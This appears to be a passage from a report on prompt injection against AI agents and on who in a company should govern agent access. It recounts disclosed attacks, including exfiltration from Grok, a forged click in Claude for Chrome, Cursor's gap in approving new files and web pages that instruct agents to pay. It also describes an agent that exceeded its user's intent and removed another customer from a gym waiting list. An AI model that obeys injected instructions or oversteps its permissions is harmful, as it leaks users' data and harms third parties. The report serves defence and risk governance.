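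Two days after the Copilot patch, Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the web version of xAI's chatbot, Grok. A user only had to ask Grok to summarise a hostile web page. Grok then sent the attacker the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and everything the user had typed in the conversation, which in the demonstration included health information.

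Adversa had disguised the instructions so that input filters could not read them. But it mainly blames the software around the model, which let an outside page trigger a tool that could open any web address, allowed private data into the address, and did not ask the user to confirm. Ars Technica shares David C's pessimism about a cure for prompt injection, but limiting where Grok could send data would have contained this attack even if the model remained just as vulnerable.

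Adversa reported the flaw on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer two more messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August, eleven weeks after the report. Adversa sells a security product for coding agents and uses its article to promote it, but Ars Technica also reported on 20 August that Grok was still leaking data.

### Four reports in July 2026

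Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups them as one shared flaw. One team forged a click in Anthropic's browser extension, and another planted false memories. The other two attacks involved a tampered open-weight model and changes to the connectors that link agents to outside services. The grouping is reasonable as a warning about giving agents broad access, but a tampered model and a changed connector are not prompt injections, and a filter on incoming emails would detect neither. A company needs to check what it installs and whether it later changes.

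The forged click shows that a failure can lie well outside the language model. Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude operate a user's browser, including websites where the user is already signed in. The security company Manifold Security found that another extension could start certain Claude tasks by imitating a click. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Constantin writes that any installed extension could do this, but The Hacker News (2026), a security news site that inspected the code itself, writes that the other extension must be able to run a script on Claude's website.

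Anthropic had already fixed part of the problem. In April another company, LayerX, had shown that a rogue extension could give Claude for Chrome any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside requests to nine fixed tasks, so an attacker could no longer write the instructions. Claude for Chrome still did not check that a person had made the click.

Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection, although the prompts were Anthropic's own and the attacker supplied no text for Claude to misread. LayerX's description of the April flaw as a confused deputy also fits this attack. It worked whichever Claude model the user had selected, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented it.

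The severity of the attack depended on the extension's approval setting. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold scored the flaw at 7.7. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and Manifold scored it at 9.6. These are Manifold's own scores, and The Hacker News found no CVE entry for the flaw.

Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying weakness under LayerX's report. The vulnerable code was unchanged in the version released on 7 July, and Anthropic had issued no patch by 14 July, although it had marked an internal report on the matter as resolved. The Hacker News noted that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic was planning a fix or had decided that the remaining risk did not justify one. Customers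 could therefore be exposed to a risk that Anthropic had accepted without telling them. Hexnode, which sells device-management software, found no public reports of exploitation as of 16 July.

The problem also affected other companies' products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported in September that researchers had used one extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Claude. Some demonstrations could reach files and device sensors as well as browser data.

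### A gap in Cursor's approval rule

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In 2025 Aim Security, the company that discovered EchoLeak, found that text from outside sources could lead the agent to run an attacker's commands on a programmer's computer. The text might arrive through a connected tool that fetches messages or documents.

The failed control was an approval rule. According to MITRE's CVE record, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited certain sensitive settings files, but not before it created them. If the file that controlled the agent's tools did not yet exist, a hijacked agent could create it and use it to start a program. Aim also found, according to SecurityWeek, that suggested changes to this file took effect before the user accepted them.

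The agent's privileges determined how much damage this flaw could do. Aim told The Hacker News (*Cursor AI Code Editor Fixed Flaw Allowing Attackers to Run Commands*, 2025) that Cursor runs with developer-level privileges. On many programmers' computers, those privileges would give access to source code and to the passwords or keys for other company systems. The same flaw would have exposed less at a company that ran the agent in an isolated environment.

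Aim reported the problem on 7 July 2025, as SC Media recounts, and Cursor released version 1.3 with a fix on 29 July. But the CVE record lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable, so a company that installed 1.3 after reading the early news might have wrongly assumed it was protected. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6, and CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 5 August, when the CVE record was published.

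The repair did not end this type of flaw. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog and so a weaker source than the CVE records, reports that Cursor patched the same underlying weakness three times in 2026. It also describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. After a user approved fetching a web page, the agent changed the file that controls which code Kiro runs. A warning sometimes appeared, but Kiro loaded the changed file whatever the user answered. Amazon deployed a fix on 3 April 2026 but did not publish its advisory until 22 July, so customers had no public advisory about the dangerous older version for almost sixteen weeks.

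### Attack pages on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns in which attackers hid instructions for AI agents on public websites. The attackers also manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages. One campaign imitated software documentation and told agents they needed to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents to treat the fake site as the official one.

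Zscaler tested the payment page on an agent with a browser and a payment tool, using 26 models. Four made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama models. No real money was at risk, and Zscaler had deliberately set no spending limit. In the cryptocurrency test, two models accepted the fake site as legitimate under some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the official site for comparison.

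These tests ran in a sandbox, so Zscaler's claim that they demonstrate "measurable real-world impact" is too strong. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suggests that the payments may have come from earlier attacks. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not have proved that the victim was an agent.

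An entry in the OECD's incident database nevertheless states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses". The entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), has a summary that is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could record a loss that the original investigation did not find.

The attackers may have chosen the price deliberately. Amit Banker, a director of security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that attackers may ask for $1–5 because such amounts stay within typical agent spending limits and do not trigger fraud alerts. If Banker is right, a company could not stop these attacks only by limiting the size of each payment, and would also have to decide whom an agent may pay.

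Other security companies have seen similar activity. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported web-based injections in the wild. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. These reports show that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed.

### Harm without an attacker

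The clearest harm to another person in this set of cases did not involve an attack. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a customer's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, adds that the agent removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). The agent could not undo the removal.

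ASD treats this as specification gaming, in which an AI system achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. The user wanted a place in a class but had not explicitly approved taking someone else's. An injection filter would have found nothing, because the instruction came from the user.

Tighter permissions might have helped. The user could have let the assistant look for classes but not change bookings, and the gym could have prevented one customer's account from affecting another customer's place. ASD advises individuals to avoid giving agents broad access and to have a person review and approve their actions. It advises online services to authenticate users appropriately. The gym had not chosen to use the agent, but its system still needed rules that would work when a customer used one.

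### What a selected set of cases can support

| Case | What the system could reach | What failed | Earlier decision that set the size of the harm | Response | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An employee's emails and files | Injection classifier, link filter, list of approved sites | Strangers' mail shared a context with internal files; employees' file access | Microsoft: about four months | Demonstration |
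| CoSnitch, 2026 | Connected mail, files and calendar | No check that the user had made the request | Which accounts the user connected | Microsoft: about eight months | Demonstration |
| Grok, 2026 | Conversation and basic user details | Text filters; no limit on outgoing data | Outside pages could trigger a tool with internet access | xAI: unfixed after eleven weeks | Demonstration |
| Claude for Chrome, 2026 | Gmail, latest document, calendar | No check for a genuine click | Whether tasks ran without approval | Anthropic: unfixed after nearly eight weeks | Demonstration |
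| Cursor, 2025 | Whatever the programmer's account could reach | Approval rule omitted new files | Agent ran with the programmer's privileges | Cursor: first fix after 22 days | Demonstration |
| Zscaler's payment page, 2026 | A payment tool, in the test | Four of 26 models obeyed the page | No spending limit, set on purpose for the test | No single supplier to fix it | Real attack page, no identified victim |
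| Gym booking, 2026 | The gym's waiting list | No injection involved | Agent could change another customer's place | ASD issued advice | One customer lost a place |

These cases cannot show how common such flaws are, because researchers choose well-known products and mostly publish the attacks that work. Testing several products with the same kinds of attack is more informative because it also counts the products that resisted. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reports one such test, in which four of seven popular AI browsers were vulnerable to attacks that tricked the agent into handing over personal data. Seven products are too few to estimate a reliable rate.

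The repair times have a similar bias. Researchers have more reason to publicise a slow supplier than a fast one, and they sometimes publish before the repair because the supplier has stopped replying. Even so, these repairs took from 22 days to about eight months, so a company cannot count on a quick fix. In the meantime, it can disconnect an account or switch off a feature, provided someone has the authority.

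An investigator who traces the harm to an earlier decision will always find one, because someone gave the system access to whatever it exposed. The decision may still have been right, since the same access may have saved thousands of hours of work. To judge the decision, a company would need to compare similar systems with different permissions and measure both the losses and the useful work.

Claude for Chrome comes closest to such a comparison, because its two settings differed only in the approval step. Manifold did not measure how many users would have approved the forged task.

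## Who decides what an AI agent may do, and who answers for it?

No single role in a company is well placed to make every decision that affects what a prompt injection can do. A department head knows what an AI agent is for, the security chief knows how attackers could misuse it, and the board can overrule both but rarely reviews individual tools. Companies therefore have to divide the decisions, and many professionals in this area are unsure how their own employer has done so. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, govern and secure IT, asked more than 3,400 professionals who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm in their organisation. Of these, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% did not know.

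### Six decisions and the people who could make them

Six decisions directly affect an organisation's exposure to prompt injection: whether to approve a use, which data and tools the agent gets, whether to accept the residual risk, when to allow an exception, when to change the model, and when to stop the system. At the company with the email assistant, five people or groups could make these decisions. They include a data owner, who decides who may use a particular set of records, and an AI committee, in which people from several departments review AI projects.

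| Candidate | What they know | What they can usually decide | Which way their incentives push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner (head of customer service) | What the work needs and which mistakes customers tolerate | Whether the department uses a tool | Towards approval, because the department gains the saved time |
| Security chief | How attacks work and what the logs show | Security standards and emergency shutdowns | Towards refusal, because a breach costs them more than a delay |
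| Data owner | Why the company holds the records and who needs them | Who may use those records | Towards narrow access, because they gain little from the assistant |
| AI committee | Concerns of legal, personnel, security and business staff | Whatever the board has delegated | Towards delay, because no member answers alone |
| Board | The company's aims and risk appetite, but few technical details | Anything | Towards general rules, because directors rarely see a single tool |

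A company can change these incentives. If it charges the cost of a breach to the customer-service budget, for example, the head of customer service has a reason to want narrower access.

The head of customer service is the obvious person to propose the assistant but should not approve it without review from outside the department. In an interview with the Australian advisory firm ADAPT, Matt Sumner describes a manufacturer whose chief executive pushed through infrared sensors to detect strain in workers' muscles and joints. The chief executive meant well and had personally won over the unions, but the project failed. Staff worried that the company would monitor their visits to the kitchen and bathroom, and that the data might affect their insurance. Sumner thinks somebody would have raised these concerns if the board, the personnel department and the security chief had discussed the project.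 A committee could ask similar questions about the email assistant, such as whether the company has told customers that software reads their mail.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has proposed how to divide responsibility for AI agents' use of data and tools. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* makes leaders, from board members to department heads, responsible for defining permitted uses, including limits on an agent's access to data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agent, while cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards and look for weaknesses. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* (2026), the update keeps the same four areas of guidance and adds case studies and practices for third-party agents.

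IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Under this rule the email assistant could still open every customer's record, because the service staff can. David C relays a much tighter rule, which limits the assistant to what the sender of the email may see. The difference mattered in EchoLeak, where Copilot had only the employee's own access, as IMDA would recommend, but a stranger's email could still extract the employee's files. The data owner therefore has to consider whose messages the assistant reads as well as who operates it.

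One named person who can weigh the benefit against the loss should decide whether to accept the residual risk. IMDA tells organisations to determine whether this risk is tolerable, but its list of duties does not assign that decision to any team. The head of customer service is a sensible choice for the risk of undeserved refunds, because that department gets the benefit and can pay for the mistakes. A leak would mainly harm customers, who have no say in the decision, so an executive or the board should decide whether to accept that risk.

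Someone other than the requester should approve exceptions to an agent's access limits. Suppose a faulty product forces a recall, and customer service asks to let the assistant open all the affected accounts for two weeks. The head of customer service is a poor judge of the request because they are under the most pressure to answer customers quickly. The data owner knows why the limit exists and can set an end date for the extra access, which people may otherwise forget to withdraw.

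Models differ greatly in how well they resist injection, even when they come from the same supplier, so a change of model is more than routine maintenance. The head of customer service can judge whether a cheaper model writes good replies, but the security chief needs to repeat the injection tests before the change, because the earlier results applied to a different model.

The assistant must be stopped quickly, because a late stop may expose records that the company cannot get back, while a needless one slows replies for some hours. Any employee on duty should therefore be able to stop it without asking, even though restarting it needs the risk owner's consent. In ISACA's poll, 32% of respondents believed that they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, 7% thought it would take longer, and 56% did not know. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* adds that 39%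 did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. Some respondents were auditors or privacy specialists, who may not know about a procedure that exists. But ISACA is right that an organisation should be able to answer quickly who can halt a system, under what conditions and how fast.

### Where AI security belongs in an organisation

In a column for SC Media, a security practitioner argues that governance comes first because companies create much of their AI risk before any security control becomes relevant, when they choose a supplier, approve an application or decide what information a model will receive. If those decisions are poor, the columnist writes, security teams inherit risks that technical controls "were never designed to solve". The columnist says most organisations already have boards that review system designs, suppliers and business risks, and that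 these can add questions about AI without creating a new bureaucracy.

ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* argues that organisations should handle AI as part of their existing cyber security. Incident response, supplier checks, staff training, data protection and reports to the board should all cover AI. For the email assistant, this would mean that the on-call staff who already respond to stolen passwords also respond to a hijacked agent.

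In the ADAPT interview, Sumner says it is a mistake to treat AI risk as cyber risk. Traditional security protects a company from attackers, insiders and failures, whereas AI is something the company uses. Sumner thinks the biggest danger is that an organisation trusts a model too much, which is a business problem. Sumner therefore wants an AI committee with members from across the organisation, and thinks the board should be accountable. Sumner's company sells a training and credential programme in AI governance, so it would benefit if more organisations took this view.

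The SC Media columnist and ISACA start from different positions, but both want to extend existing processes. Sumner disagrees with them because a security department that runs the whole process may never ask whether workers will accept infrared sensors. Help Net Security's *AI security governance converts disorder into deliberate innovation* acknowledges this weakness in integrated governance, where general security concerns can crowd out problems specific to AI. It also warns that a standalone structure can duplicate work and lose touch with the company's wider risk management. It favours starting with separate governance for the most pressing risks, then moving whatever works into the existing structure.

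Prompt injection fits both categories in Sumner's distinction. An outsider attacks the assistant, but the attack does damage because the company gave a model access to customer records and the ability to send email. A committee is well suited to deciding whether to grant that access, but poorly suited to responding to an attack outside working hours. None of these writers compares incidents at companies organised in different ways, so the case for each structure rests on argument and experience.

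### When the security chief cannot refuse

ADAPT points out that accountability for AI can fall to the security chief by default when an organisation has no clear governance structure. ISACA's figure of 13% suggests that this is not the usual arrangement, but disputes seem common. In a survey by HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, 73% reported internal conflict over who owned AI security controls. The figure does not measure how serious those conflicts were.

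Suppose the head of customer service has already connected the email assistant to the whole customer database, but the security chief must answer for any leak. The security chief can buy a detector, watch the logs and train the staff, but cannot narrow the access that determines how much an attacker could take. Because the detector is the security chief's main control, it is likely to be set too strictly, which delays replies to genuine customers. The head of customer service has little reason to give up any access, because someone else will take the blame. The company has in effect accepted the risk of a large leak without a decision by anyone authorised to accept it.

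Giving the security chief a veto would solve part of the problem, but a security chief who is blamed for breaches and gets no credit for faster replies may refuse too much. It seems better to let the security chief block the assistant only until the head of customer service accepts the risk in writing. Disagreements would go to an executive who is responsible for both departments and so has to consider the slow replies as well as the possible leak.

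The person who signs also needs an accurate picture of the risk. In a survey of 1,000 IT professionals by the security company Heimdal, reported by TechRound, 29% of senior executives in the United States said that their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff who managed it. In Britain, the figures were 18% and 11%. The staff are not necessarily right, because executives may know of safeguards that their staff do not. Still, an executive who accepts a risk should read the security team's assessment, not only a summary by the department that wants the system.

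### AI tools that nobody approved

All of these arrangements depend on someone asking for permission. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the organisation's approval. Suppose an employee finds the company's assistant too slow and connects a personal AI account to the work mailbox. Because the employee has not asked anyone, no data owner has limited what the tool may read, and there is no risk owner.

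The technical controls miss it too. The employee signs in with a valid password, so the mail system records normal access. The personal tool then processes the mail on its supplier's servers, where the company's detector and its checks on tool calls do not run. An injected email can reach a model the company has never tested, and the stolen data may leave from a network the company cannot monitor. HackingPassion, a personal blog, describes an attack of this kind on Microsoft Copilot that security tools on the user's computer did not detect. The attack continued after the user closed Copilot, until the signed-in session expired.

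Shadow AI can also grow inside an approved product. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without writing code. Researchers at the security company Tenable used a simple injection on one such agent to obtain credit card details and book a trip for $0 (*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, 2025). A company might have approved Copilot Studio years earlier without reviewing the agents its staff later built. The SC Media columnist adds that suppliers keep putting AI features into software organisations already own, and concludes that finding out where AI is in use is one of the first duties of governance.

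A written ban does little about tools nobody can see. The company can instead set its mail system to refuse connections from outside applications until an administrator approves them. An employee who wants a new tool then has to ask, and the request reaches the data owner. This does not stop anyone from copying a customer's message into a chatbot on a personal phone. Providing an approved assistant that works well enough may do more to prevent that.

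### What the supplier can change and what the customer can

The supplier controls the model, and the deployer controls the data and most of the permissions. The supplier also chooses the product's default settings, which the deployer can often change if an administrator notices them.

EchoLeak needed action from both Microsoft and the customer. Only Microsoft could repair the faulty link filter, and only the customer could reduce the number of files that each employee, and therefore Copilot, could open. With Grok, only xAI could restrict where the chatbot sent data, so a worried company could do little except stop using it.

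IMDA holds the deploying organisation accountable for what its agents do, even when other companies supply the parts. It advises deployers to check how their contracts divide duties for security, performance and data protection, and whether the product offers access keys with limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If something is missing, IMDA suggests building a substitute or narrowing the use, for instance by withholding sensitive data. Narrowing the use is important for small companies, which may be unable to negotiate a contract with a large supplier but can still decide what to connect to the agent.

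A product can change after the customer has approved it. HackingPassion notes that Microsoft turned on Anthropic's Claude models by default in Copilot for most of its business customers on 7 January 2026. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 repeatedly within two months of its release on 9 June. Goldman (2026) reported on 10 June, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the company had withdrawn hidden limits on the model's abilities after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". In August, Anthropic reduced the model's blocks on biology questions by about 85% because they had stopped too many harmless requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Neither change was about prompt injection, but both altered a product that customers had already tested.

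The model can change in the middle of a task. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request about cyber security, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic notifies the user. This would rarely affect a shop's email assistant, but if a software company's customers write in about security bugs, a model with a different resistance to injection might handle some of their mail.

### When a supplier does not accept a finding as a flaw

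Antigravity is a code editor from Google with a built-in AI agent. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed that text hidden in an online programming guide could make the agent steal passwords and source code. Google had dealt with such risks through a disclaimer to users. Willison relays one researcher's complaint that Google had classed a report as "intended behavior". Google also listed data theft and running an attacker's code through its browser agent as "known issues" that it was working on but would not pay researchers to report.

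Some of the flaws predated Antigravity, which uses code that Google licensed from the makers of an earlier editor, Windsurf. In *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger found that vulnerabilities reported to Windsurf in May 2025 were still present, and that Google began to document them publicly only after researchers reported them again.

A disclaimer leaves the risk with users who cannot change the model or the editor, though it is better than silence, and no supplier can promise to stop every injection. These users can only limit what a hijacked agent could reach. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

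Google treated another Antigravity flaw differently. The company Pillar Security found a way to run an attacker's code even with the editor's Secure Mode switched on. According to CyberScoop, Pillar reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google released a patch on 28 February and paid a reward. Google probably responded differently because it had promised a specific protection with Secure Mode, which the flaw broke, but had made no comparable promise about injection in general. Before relying on a protection, a customer should therefore find out whether the supplier would treat a way around it as a vulnerability.

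Suppliers sometimes refuse to treat a flaw as a security issue because they think a user's own setting covers it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a coding assistant that could take instructions from a file name. The supplier answered that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that lets users indicate whether they trust a project's files, should prevent such attacks. That answer makes each programmer responsible for a security decision, and many probably do not know that a file name can influence the assistant.

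A vendor can also be right to reject a vulnerability report. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft Copilot, including a way to reveal its system prompt and a way to run commands in its isolated test environment. Microsoft closed the reports, arguing that they did not meet its official criteria for a vulnerability, according to TecnetOne's *Copilot and Prompt Injection*. Revealing a system prompt may harm nobody, and Anthropic publishes its own. Commands run in an isolated environment matter much less if they cannot reach other users or their data.

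Google's overall record suggests that refusals are common. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led to a change. Google says this is similar to the rate for its other products, so the low figure does not show that it takes AI reports less seriously.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

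In June 2026 a supplier, several researchers and the US government disagreed over whether anyone had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic added classifiers that block dangerous requests so that it could sell Fable 5 to the public.

Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and published its answers on subjects including cyber security and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's view that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said that some of Pliny's examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the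 others contained only public information.

Other definitions gave different answers. 0DIN, a company that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities, counted 11 working jailbreaks of Fable 5, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7 (*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, 2026). Testing ended early, so 0DIN regards 11 as a minimum. By its count, Fable 5 was far more robust than its predecessors, but people had certainly jailbroken it.

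Researchers at Amazon then found that Fable 5 would identify vulnerabilities in code if they presented the task as a routine fix. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the technique needed only three words. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

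Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to read the Amazon paper, rejected the government's judgement. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the Amazon paper did not describe a bypass, because defenders find bugs, fix them and test the repairs every day. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but their support is weaker evidence than it looks because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper.

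Anthropic also considered the finding minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It says it had deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only for requests within this margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

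Anthropic thus urgently fixed something it did not consider dangerous, after the government had judged it dangerous enough to restrict the model. When Anthropic announced its fixes on 30 June, it did not mention Pliny's examples, which it had not accepted as a jailbreak. In both cases the response followed the judgement of whoever had power over the product. Customers had no part in either judgement, but they lost the model for nearly three weeks, and the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris, who had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, complained in July of "trigger-happy guardrails".

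Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lack, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack and is easy to find. If it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it scores 0 regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

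This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it gives considerable influence to whoever chooses the tools for comparison. The government and Anthropic could have used the same scale in June and still disagreed. Even on the established scale for software flaws, Microsoft and the US vulnerability database gave EchoLeak different scores. Anthropic's scale also doesn't account for what a particular customer could lose. The company with the email assistant needs its own rating that treats a flaw letting strangers read customer records as critical, even if the supplier calls it minor or a known issue.

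### Decision rights for the email assistant

In the example company, the head of customer service is the risk owner for everyday mistakes, and the chief executive for a leak of customer data. The company is large enough to have a separate security chief and data owner. In a firm of ten people, one person might hold most of these rights, and the written limits would then matter more than the division of roles. The law may also reserve some decisions for particular people.

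| Decision | Who decides | Who must agree or advise | Limit | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the risk appetite | Board | Chief executive advises | No arrangement that knowingly lets one customer see another's data | Board |
| Approve the use | Head of customer service | AI committee must agree | Questions about orders and deliveries, but no legal claims | Head of customer service |
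| Grant access to records | Data owner | Security chief must agree | The sender's own orders, without payment details | Data owner |
| Grant tools | Head of customer service | Security chief must agree | Drafts and replies to the customer's registered address; no changes to accounts | Head of customer service |
| Accept everyday residual risk, such as a wrong refund | Head of customer service | Security chief gives a written assessment | Expires after six months or when the model changes | Head of customer service |
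| Accept the residual risk of a data leak | Chief executive | Security chief and data owner give written assessments | Expires after six months or when the model changes | Chief executive |
| Allow an exception on records | Data owner, never the person asking | Security chief must agree | Ends automatically after 14 days | Data owner |
| Change the model or turn on a new feature | Head of customer service | Security chief must agree, after new injection tests | If the supplier makes the change first, the assistant only writes drafts until the tests are complete | Head of customer service |
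| Stop the assistant | Any employee on duty in customer service or security | Nobody | Immediate; staff answer mail by hand | Security chief, who must keep the switch working; no penalty for a needless stop |
| Restart it | Head of customer service, or the chief executive after a leak | Security chief must agree | Only after the security team has found the cause | Whoever approves the restart |
| Connect another AI tool to work mail | Data owner | Security chief must agree | The mail system refuses all other connections | Data owner |
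| Rate a flaw that the supplier calls minor | Security chief | Data owner advises | Rating depends on the records within reach | Security chief |
| Settle a disagreement between these people | Chief executive | Both sides put their case in writing | Within two working days; the disputed access stays off until then | Chief executive |

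## How can an attack rate be turned into a limit on acceptable risk?

A company can turn an attack success rate into a limit by combining it with the number of attacks it expects, the harm one successful attack would do, and the chance of that harm it is willing to accept. A success rate of 2% might be acceptable for an assistant that can only look up opening hours, but not for one that can open every customer's file. Suppliers publish some success rates and a company can measure its own, but it mostly has to guess the number of attacks.

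### From a board's sentence to a pass mark

The board of the company with the email assistant has ruled out any arrangement that knowingly lets one customer see another's data. This rule expresses a risk appetite, but nobody can test the assistant against it, because "knowingly" sets no limit on the chance of an accidental leak. The company has to name the event it wants to prevent, in this case an injected email that makes the assistant disclose other customers' records. It then has to set the highest chance of that event it will tolerate in a year, with a lower limit where more records could be disclosed.

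A short formula connects that chance to an attack success rate. If each attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attacks are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the company expects 50 attacks a year and will tolerate a 5% chance that at least one succeeds. If p is the chance that any single attack succeeds, solving 1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives a p of about 0.1%, or one attack in a thousand.

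The formula also shows how many attacks a test needs. A system that fails against one attack in a thousand would still survive 100 attacks about 90% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence. The chance of a clean run falls below 5% only after about 3,000 attacks. The table applies both calculations to three limits the company might set. The limits, the 50 attacks and the cost of £5 for each disclosed record are all invented.

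| Records one success could expose | Cost of one success | Tolerated chance of at least one success a year | Highest success rate per attack | Test attempts needed without a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | £2,500 | 65% | 2.1% | About 140 |
| 10,000 | £50,000 | 5% | 0.1% | About 2,900 |
| 100,000 | £500,000 | 0.5% | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The technology news site VentureBeat advises companies to run their own injection test before any agent goes live, and to hold back an agent if the attack success rate is above a set threshold. The company should write the threshold down before the test. Otherwise the department that wants the agent can argue afterwards that the result is low enough.

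A published rate of zero needs similar caution. In a browser test that Anthropic reported in September 2026, no attack on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 scenarios with auto mode on. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, the true share of vulnerable situations could still be as high as 2.7%, by the same 5% standard. Anthropic selected the scenarios rather than drawing them at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

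### Why repeated attempts do not follow the formula

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show that the formula can overestimate risk when attempts are not independent. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan used attacks that had already worked against several models and measured how often an attacker succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%. With a p of 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

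The gap arises because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose that attacks never work against 37% of targets, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance against the other 63%. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but ten attempts now succeed against 34% of targets and 100 attempts against 63%, almost exactly as Gray Swan measured. Real targets are unlikely to divide so neatly, and other mixtures would also fit. But whenever some targets are harder than others, the formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed, because further attempts add little against the hard targets.

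Successes also cluster in Anthropic's newer browser test. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, about 23% of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one success in their ten attempts. Instead, the 29 successes fell in 10 scenarios (9%), where nearly three in ten attempts worked. An attacker who has found a vulnerable scenario therefore has much better odds than the average, and a company that discovers one successful attack should expect others by the same route.

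An attacker who learns can succeed more often than a constant success rate would predict. The agent swarm that Kurakin and colleagues built broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. At a constant success rate per attempt, the second figure would have been only about 26%. Later attempts were more productive, probably because the agents shared notes on earlier ones. A company therefore needs to measure the rate at several numbers of attempts, since it cannot reliably calculate one from another.

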